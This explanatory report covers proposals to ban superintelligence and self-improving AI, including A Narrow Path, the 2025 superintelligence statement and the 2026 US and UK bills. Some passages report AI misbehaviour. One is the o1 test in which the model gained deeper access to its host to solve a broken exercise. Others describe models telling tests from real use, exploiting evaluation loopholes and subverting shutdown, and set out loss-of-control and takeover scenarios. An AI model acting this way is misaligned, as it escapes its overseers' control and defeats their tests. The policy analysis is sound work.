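# Banning whole directions of AI research: superintelligence, self-improving AI and unbounded systems

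## What does it mean to ban a line of AI research?

A ban on a line of AI research is a law or treaty that makes a whole kind of work illegal, whoever does it and however carefully. Governments usually regulate technology less strictly, by allowing the work under safety conditions or punishing people who cause harm. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators think neither approach will be enough for the most powerful AI, and they want governments to ban certain directions entirely. The campaign group ControlAI published a plan along these lines, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in 2025, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

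The main target is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Close the Gates* (2024), an essay against building such systems, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the example of a system more capable at theoretical physics than the entire community of theoretical physicists, including its institutions. Legal definitions can set a much lower threshold. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar counted as superintelligence any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

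Another target is recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same, with people doing less and less of the work. Aguirre described the beginnings of such a loop in 2024, when AI was already helping people write code, design chips and improve training algorithms, but people still drove most of the cycle. How far it has moved since then is disputed, though Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) noted an estimate by the evaluator METR. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution.

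Both ideas rely on the concept of an AI agent. An agent is a model inside software that gives it memory, a web browser and control of a computer. This lets it pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. If AI ever takes over AI research, agents will do that research.

### Where in the making of a model a ban can apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Making one takes several steps, and legislators can ban any of them.

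AI development starts with research ideas. Engineers choose a design for a neural network, which is a web of simple processing units, and a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from rules the engineers write. A ban at the research stage would forbid work on particular methods, such as a procedure by which an AI system redesigns its own training. This would be the earliest possible ban, and probably the hardest to police, because developing ideas takes few people and sometimes little equipment.

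A ban can also target computing power, which is much harder to hide. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most computationally intensive phase uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

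Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training they refine it, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Aguirre wants to ban training any one network with more than a fixed total amount of computation. Such a limit would constrain pre-training more than post-training. Bengio and colleagues describe how the Chinese lab DeepSeek used the outputs of one model, R1, to teach another much of its reasoning skill, reportedly for about $10,000 beyond the cost of the second model's pre-training.

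Developers also test models, usually alternating between testing and further training. A rule at this stage makes testing a condition of deployment. S. 2938, a bill before the US Senate, would ban the deployment of advanced systems that haven't met federal evaluation requirements and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the copy on congress.wiki.

After testing a model, a company can use it internally, sometimes long before release. This matters a great deal for RSI, because a company can use its models to improve the next ones without having any customers. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about internally deployed systems. A ban that covered only products would miss them. Reason reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit developing, possessing and funding a forbidden system, as well as deploying it internally or externally.

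Release is the last step. A company may let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, so a ban imposed after an open release is too late to withdraw that model.

A ban on ideas or computing takes effect before a dangerous system exists, but it also stops a lot of harmless work, since the same chips and methods are used in medicine and weather forecasting. A ban on release can target the dangerous system fairly precisely, but by then the system is already running somewhere.

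### Bans, moratoria, licences and thresholds

People use the word "ban" for several kinds of rules. A category ban, in the strict sense, forbids a whole kind of research or system with no end date. For example, the Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

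A moratorium ends on a set date or once certain conditions, called lifting conditions, are met. For example, under the data center bill, as worded in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt "shall not be lifted until legislation is passed" that expressly ends it.

Under a licence, the work is legal for anyone who first satisfies an authority. After its temporary pause on advanced AI ended, the Sanders–Casar bill would require developers to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The bill therefore contains a ban, a moratorium and a licence, each for a different class of system, and people arguing about "the ban" often confuse them.

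A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. S. 2938 sets it at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to the bill. That is about five times the estimate of 2 × 10^25 that Aguirre gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A threshold only determines which systems a ban, moratorium or licence covers.

Finally, a ban can outlaw particular uses of a technology without restricting the technology itself. The proposed Guard Act in the US Senate would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors, whatever model they use.

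These rules overlap more than their names suggest. A moratorium works as a ban if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it, and so does a licence that no applicant can obtain. But the form still matters to the people under the rule. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill because its central prohibition is permanent and unilateral, though he could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, and wants a federal AI agency. He prefers wording from Aguirre under which developers may build more capable systems only when they can "demonstrate with high assurance" to an independent authority that they have enough control. Marcus likes that this would give companies a standard to meet, and therefore a reason to pay for safety research.

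### The argument for banning a category

Supporters of category bans do not all reason alike, but the core of their case fits in four lines:

1. Nobody can reliably predict, before training a more powerful model, what it will be able to do.
2. With a sufficiently capable system, a single failure could be irreversible.
3. Dangerous progress can go unnoticed, even by the people making it.
4. So a rule that waits for a warning may act too late, and the law should forbid the dangerous kind of work in advance.

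Aguirre acknowledges that, for a given design, more training computation reliably improves performance on clearly defined measures. It is much harder to predict what those improvements will mean for general ability. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Developers also add abilities after training, by giving a model tools or more time to reason, so even a perfect forecast for the base model would miss those later additions.

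The simple case of irreversibility is an open release, which nobody can take back. A more speculative case is a general loss of human control. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose staff works at 100 times the executive's speed. The executive might still sign the decisions but would soon have no real grasp of them, even if the staff were perfectly loyal. Aguirre adds that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an advanced system reliably care about what people want. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, quotes Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who argue that policy cannot rely on trial and error where there is "a single trial, and zero tolerance for error". No experiment has shown that a loss of control on this scale would happen or would be permanent. The prediction is an inference from what a system with such abilities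 could do, so readers who doubt that AI will have them will also doubt the prediction.

The evidence on unnoticed progress is more direct, but mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before deployment. They also find that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so tests can raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers. The chance of a miss, combined with how little outsiders see of a company's internal systems, helps the case for a ban.

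Opponents of a ban reject different parts of the argument for it. The companies that publish safety frameworks, 12 of them in 2025, in effect reject the claim that danger will go unnoticed. They keep building, test as they go, and tighten safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold, which makes sense only if the tests give warning in time. Some people also reject the claim that abilities are unpredictable. They expect AI to improve in smooth, foreseeable steps, which gives them another reason to favor this approach.

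Libertarian-leaning critics, and those who worry most about present harms, reject the argument that the harm would be irreversible, or at least refuse to legislate on that basis. Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Marcus quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who would rather address actual risks than ban things over hypothetical ones. Most of the law works this way, and the approach is sound wherever society can absorb the first injury and learn from it. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence would be such a case.

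Others accept that the danger is real but oppose a ban. Goldstein agrees that time to act is running out, but expects Washington to stay deadlocked for years and so looks to a coalition of AI companies with common testing and security rules. Marcus thinks a ban by one country would guarantee that the United States falls behind.

The three premises also don't justify a category ban on their own. They count against rules that wait for a warning, but a strict licence also acts in advance, because it keeps the work illegal until the developer proves it safe. Supporters of a ban need to add that nobody can currently supply such proof, or that no regulator could be trusted to judge it. Aguirre's view of the control problem would justify the first claim. But that claim is about the present state of science, which might change, so it supports a moratorium with a demanding condition for lifting it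 better than it supports a permanent ban.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known early attempt to stop a line of AI work sought only a temporary pause. On March 22, 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, eventually counted 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the pause never happened.

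The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, as critics immediately pointed out. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published nine days after the letter, answers that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It stresses that this would affect only a very small pool of developers and would not ban AI research in general.

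This was a pause on scale. An inspector can in principle count chips and hours and apply the rule before a training run begins, without any theory of intelligence. But scale is only a proxy for capability. A developer with a better method could build a more capable system while staying under the limit, and this has become easier. Bengio and colleagues found that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

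A ban can instead target a result, so that developers can't get around it by changing their methods. The signatories of the 2025 statement want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, however much or little computing it takes, until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which strictly speaking makes it a moratorium. But inspectors would have nothing to count, because whether a project is heading for superintelligence depends on what the finished system will be able to do, and supporters of a ban say nobody can know that in advance. Aguirre's proposal tries to combine the two approaches by using an indefinite cap on scale to keep developers away from superintelligence.

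Any such ban has to meet three conditions. First, it must define the illegal work clearly enough that a researcher, a company lawyer and a judge can identify it before anyone does it. Marcus already thinks the Sanders–Casar bill is naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human ability. Second, someone outside the laboratory must be able to detect forbidden work, including work that never leads to a product. Third, those able to do the work must comply, even when a rival might not. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about slowing down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

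## What do A Narrow Path and the 2025 superintelligence statement ask for?

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. Both call for a ban on superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* proposes three phases, four safety conditions and a licensing system. The statement is one sentence long and does not mention enforcement.

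### The three phases of the plan

In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI assumes that AI could cause human extinction and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries should immediately set up laws and institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence in that time. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that rivalry between countries, or a rogue developer, doesn't undo the work. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would lay the foundations for what ControlAI calls transformative AI, systems that could profoundly change the economy but stay under human control.

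Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, defended the 20-year figure in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti called the number a forcing function. With a specific number, planners have to ask whether all the measures together would hold for that long, and can't settle for a feeling that they would help. ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. The low end came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the high end from a scenario in which scaling slows down but algorithms keep improving. Governments are slow, and Miotti said that people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to think 20 years may be too short.

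The 20-year figure is more a planning target than an expiry date. The interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that the ban should last as long as it takes to understand and align such systems, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed.

Phase 1 borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the world's AI computing power and check that each country enforces the safety conditions. In return, a joint laboratory called GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do research too advanced to be legal for private companies, and share the results with member countries after proving them safe. Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on receiving them, since a major discovery might be just as useful for weapons. Miotti conceded that some results might go only to member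 governments.

Phase 2 is how the ban might eventually end. Miotti wants a science of intelligence with its own units of measurement, much as the study of heat needed a reliable measure of temperature. Miotti argues that engineers could then find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people and stop a safety margin below it. This assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where someone could draw such a line, which nobody has shown.

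### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 depends on four safety conditions. ControlAI's later policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, restates them as prohibitions for a national regulator to enforce, and some of the wording changes make the rules broader.

ControlAI's first condition is that no AIs improve AIs. Miotti argues that developers could otherwise easily break any other limit by using one AI system to push the next one past it. The rule covers "found systems" that improve other found systems. ControlAI coined the term to keep the rule narrow, and it means AI that developers arrive at through mathematical optimization, as opposed to software that people write themselves. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) quotes the plan as saying that no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs".

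People could still improve AI themselves and use handwritten code to optimize other handwritten code. An AI tool could transcribe a meeting of AI developers, correct typos in their code or write a trivial function. Miotti said the policy also doesn't cover Nvidia's use of AI to design chips, even though better chips lead to better AI. His example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. Docker also asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti had no firm answer and would leave such edge cases to the courts.

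When a critic called this condition too onerous, ControlAI replied that it applies only to found systems and so leaves most innocuous software alone. A reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today are found systems. Both are right, because the rule would affect a small share of all software but most of the AI under debate. ControlAI loosened this limit in its later brief, which says that no AI should improve or build other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". A regulator could read "particularly" as emphasis and apply the rule to human-written AIs too.

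The next condition forbids AI systems that can break out of their environment, meaning the software or hardware a developer confines them to. Miotti's example is from OpenAI's testing of its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI gave the model a hacking exercise that was broken and impossible to solve as set. The model gained deeper access to the machine running the test, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that one. It never left the server, and people dispute whether this was a breakout, so Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases.

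Under this policy, companies could not deliberately develop models that break out of their environment, and they would have to show that their models don't. If a company discovered that a model could break out, it would have to remove or constrain that ability or give up the model. Whether a model can break out depends partly on its environment, so a company could sometimes comply by making the environment more secure without changing the model. Agents that stay within the environment their developer set would be legal under the plan. The brief is stricter because it would also let the regulator forbid a system's authorized access to outside networks if the regulator judged the scope of that access unsafe. Many ordinary agents work by using a web browser or a person's email, so their legality would depend on how the regulator used this power.

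ControlAI also wants to ban unbounded AIs. A developer would have to justify in advance what a system will be unable to do. Miotti compares this to bridge building, where engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it. The brief calls the required document a safety case, a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons.

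Narrow systems would pass easily. Miotti mentions a network trained only to find cancer in medical images, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. General systems could also be legal if the developer found a way to bound them. For example, it might show that a language model had never seen any chemistry in training and hadn't worked it out from other material. Miotti said the developer should be able to give these assurances before deployment, but the brief applies the rule to development as well, which makes a large difference to a company that wants to train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do.

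The last condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems so that they can't reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The brief contains a flat prohibition to this effect, but most of the daily work would fall to three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. By Aguirre's estimate GPT-4 took about twice that, so OpenAI would have needed one to train it.
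- A compute licence, for data centers and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities.

An unlicensed data center couldn't quickly train a model above the training threshold on its own. Even running at the licensing threshold of 10^17 operations per second, it would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^25 operations. Miotti uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for capping each data center's total power as well as limiting each training run. In arms control, "breakout time" is the time a country would need to build a bomb after it starts cheating. Inspectors who know the size of a data center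 can calculate a breakout time for AI, but the calculation would no longer hold if someone smuggled in more chips.

Miotti acknowledges that better methods could get around a compute threshold. As a backstop, ControlAI would test AI systems against remote workers. A system that outperformed them would count as crossing the threshold, however little computing it had used. Governments would still have to turn this into a formal test.

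Everything below the thresholds would stay legal without a training licence, as long as it met the other three conditions. ControlAI's brief for the United States adds automatic approval for models substantially similar to licensed ones. A developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences and AI systems and face criminal charges.

Miotti stresses that the plan isn't meant to stop AI in general, and expects AI to automate the vast majority of labor at current rates even without superintelligence. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the remote-worker test. A single system that could replace most office workers would presumably fail the test, so the automation would have to come from many narrower tools or from systems the regulator had licensed.

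### One sentence and its two conditions

The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

A short paragraph of context above the sentence uses the strict definition of superintelligence, under which AI must outdo every human at nearly everything. This is a higher bar than ControlAI's, since a system could beat remote workers at their jobs and still fall short of the best human scientists. The signatories don't ask for a ban on any precursor, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. A company could keep doing everything it does now until it was developing superintelligence itself, and it may be hard to tell when that point has been reached.

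The prohibition must stay in place until there is both scientific consensus and public support, but the wording doesn't require governments to lift it then.

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is scientific consensus. The judge could be an international panel like the one behind Bengio and colleagues' safety report, or the scientific advisory group described in ControlAI's brief, which would report to the regulator's board. Either body would have to decide whose agreement counts. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, so excluding them would lose expertise, but letting them decide would create a conflict of interest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed the statement, and it would be hard to claim a broad consensus while they still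 objected.

The scientists would also have to agree on a prediction, because there would be no record of safe superintelligences to point to. And no science is ever unanimous, so someone would have to say how much remaining risk is acceptable. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, an essay supporting the statement, says the risk of everyone dying should be "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". Other signatories might want a stricter standard.

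It is even less clear what would count as public buy-in. A legislature could vote, a country could hold a referendum, or a government could rely on opinion polls, and these could easily give different answers. It is also unclear which public has to agree. If superintelligence puts everyone at risk, there is a case for asking people outside the country that builds it, but no institution exists that could ask them. Still, this second condition would let the public turn down a technology that scientists had declared safe. That matters because the signatories' worries include economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, and even a superintelligence that its developers controlled perfectly might cause both.

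### Who signed, and what the poll found

The statement had more than 800 signatories on launch day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By July 2026 the count had reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the launch-day forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) noted that Ekō seemed to check its signatures less strictly. The total is best read as a rough measure of popular interest.

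The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the statement's signatories, alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, which organized a 2023 open letter on extinction risk, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

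Most of the people who would have to obey the prohibition did not sign the 2025 superintelligence statement. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* relays a list of notable absences that includes Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

The institute released a national poll of Americans at the same time. According to Hardin, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. A reader's summary posted under plex's announcement calls the status quo "fast, unregulated development". If respondents saw that wording, the 5% is unsurprising, since few people will choose an option that sounds reckless.

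Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't endorse the status quo as an opponent of a race, including anyone who was unsure. The 64% is better evidence because that answer is close to the statement's first condition. Most Americans in the poll leaned toward waiting, but the result doesn't show how they would weigh a delay against, say, cheaper medicine or a Chinese lead in AI.

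### What a statement without a mechanism can do

The statement's brevity probably helped it attract such different people, although nobody has tested whether a longer text would have put them off. Their explanations, which Hardin collected, differ. Bengio writes about what scientists must work out to advance safely toward superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop. Bengio could accept a ban that ends when the science is ready, while Moore's reasons point toward a permanent one. Both can sign the statement because it leaves open whether the ban would ever end, but a legislator drafting a bill would have to choose.

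ControlAI made its choices public, so critics could attack them one at a time. *Critique of The Narrow Path* accepts the conditions on breakout and unbounded systems, and perhaps the limit on general intelligence, but calls the condition on AIs improving AIs extreme. The 2025 statement has no separate parts that critics could accept or reject individually.

The main complaint against the 2025 superintelligence statement is that it contains no workable policy. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* reports this objection from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. The statement doesn't require signatories to do anything or companies to stop anything. A politician can sign it and then vote against every bill that would put the idea into practice. The 2023 pause letter was more specific, asking all AI labs to stop a particular kind of training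 for six months, although no pause followed.

The organizers describe a more modest purpose, which is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people who hold an opinion also know that the others hold it. A senator who worries about superintelligence but expects ridicule for saying so may speak up after seeing that Bannon and Rice both signed. Tegmark similarly says in Enterprise AI World's article that earlier disputes were mostly "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism has now gone mainstream.

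The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, defends it differently in Hardin's release. He says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. In the same release, Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell's reading makes the demand sound more moderate, but it brings back Ball's problem, because someone has to write the safety standard and someone has to check compliance.

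Ball's objection is correct about what the statement can do directly, but it is less convincing as a reason not to sign. Open letters seldom bind anyone, and a legislator who wants a mechanism can find one elsewhere, such as the one ControlAI had already written.

### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

After publishing the plan, ControlAI began taking it directly to lawmakers. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a two-step strategy of designing policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and persuading them to take a position. These people include legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ControlAI invites any citizen or organization to join in. It wants individual countries to pass these policies first and then build pressure for a treaty.

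ControlAI tested the approach in the United Kingdom. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly supported the campaign. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it briefed, which is a good rate for a small group. It implies that the group briefed about 60 of the more than 1,400 members of the two houses. These politicians recognized an extinction risk and supported binding rules for the most powerful AI, but someone could agree to both and still reject a 20-year prohibition or any of the four conditions. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more sympathetic than the rest.

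ControlAI has drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States, and it adapts its arguments to each audience. In the policy brief, it argues that governments have already partly promised its prohibitions, because they committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to identifying thresholds of unacceptable risk. ControlAI proposes its forbidden capabilities as those thresholds. It would also turn the AI safety institutes that several countries had set up into independent regulators, so governments would not have to create new ones.

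ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), written for the White House, adopt the administration's goal of American dominance in AI. The group argues that "tool" or "narrow" AI would be enough for cancer research, economic growth and national security. It warns against artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed humanity at every economically valuable task. "Match" is a lower threshold than the one in the 2025 statement, so a legislator who supports both documents still has to decide where to draw the line.

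Some politicians now make the case themselves. A retiring member of the House of Lords, once briefed on the effects of nuclear war, describes superintelligent AI as a threat on a similar scale in a commentary for RUSI, a London defense think tank. The campaign has also spread to other countries. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for German lawmakers calls for protecting Germans from superintelligence but asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime, apparently because someone reused the Canadian text.

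## What would the bills of 2026 make illegal?

In September 2026, lawmakers began to turn demands like ControlAI's into legislation. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a measure aimed at self-improving AI models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. None of these proposals is law, and they differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

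### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on September 3. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban on superintelligence before. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23, as S. 5493 in the Senate.

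The bill's main clause permanently forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is illegal (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). One definition covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is poor at most other things.

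The wording about human performance seems to have narrowed during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary covered systems that match people and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced text as covering systems that beat people, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise writes "exceeds". If these descriptions are exact, a model that only equalled a competent professional at most desk work would have counted as superintelligence under the summary but not under the bill.

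The bill's clause on precursors reaches much further. A trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six such traits. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

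Because the ban covers those who "possess" a model with one of these traits, a company that had stopped developing such a model would still break the law by keeping it. On a plain reading, so would a hobbyist who had downloaded the model's weights.

A separate clause would pause work on advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. ControlAI's training licence has the same threshold, while the threshold in S. 2938 is ten times higher. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

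Under this condition, the pause would end once a regulator was ready to judge whether advanced AI was safe, even if nobody had shown that it was. The pause could also be prolonged for reasons unrelated to AI. A president who disliked the law could leave posts in the department empty, or Congress could refuse to fund them.

After the pause, companies could make or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department, much as a national bank needs a federal charter. Each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment. The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of outside experts. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. If someone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

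Individuals who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, explains this as forced dissolution.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight. But some of the people the law would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because he said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also backed a ban, though not on the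 company's behalf. These endorsements are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would it outlaw models already in use?

The most damaging criticism of the bill's text, made by Reason, is that frontier laboratories, by the sponsors' own account, already possess systems that the bill would make it a crime to possess. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they warned in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors.

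A defender could dispute whether the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But the clause also covers a system that can "automate" research. Reason points out that no adverb qualifies that word, and the wording it quotes doesn't specify how much of the research a system must automate. A prosecutor could argue that a model that designs and runs a single experiment unaided has already automated some of it.

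The sponsors' best answer is probably that they meant the bill to cover today's models. They cited these abilities as reasons for the bill, so they can hardly have overlooked them. Earlier in September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had complained that AI companies promised to stop if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and then did not stop. When he introduced the bill, Sanders compared the AI race to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver has to "hit the brakes". On this view, exempting current models would reward the companies for moving faster than Congress.

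This is a reasonable defence of the bill's reach, but it makes the rest of the bill harder to understand. Charters and federal approvals are useful only if companies can lawfully own advanced models. If most frontier models already have a forbidden trait, the department would have few left to approve. The plan to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that the sponsors expect companies to remove these traits and keep the models. That might work for some hacking abilities, but the ability to do AI research would be much harder to remove because it draws on the same programming and mathematical skills that customers pay for.

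Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. This standard is demanding for AI developers because an engineer who starts a large training run knows that the model might turn out to be good at hacking, even if nobody on the project wants that.

There is still a good reason to punish recklessness, because if the law punished only intent, a company could protect itself by never asking what its models might become. But most reckless crimes involve a risk of direct harm, such as death or injury, whereas the engineer here would risk creating a trait that could lead to a dangerous system. Twenty years is a long maximum sentence for something so far removed from an injury, unless one already accepts that the eventual harm could be extinction.

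### The British bill

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A model could outdo every living scientist and still fall outside this definition if it posed no such threat, although its developer might still break the bill's rules on precursors.

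It would be a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, or to intentionally deploy or operate one. A person charged with intentional development could not argue in their defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a sideline to other research. The prohibitions would bind the Crown, so the British government could not build such a system either.

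The draft sorts precursors into three groups and treats each differently:

- Resources are measurable inputs such as computing power. People could still buy and sell them, but the government would monitor the supply.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has a skill only if it can exercise it independently, with people playing a nominal part or merely carrying out its directions.
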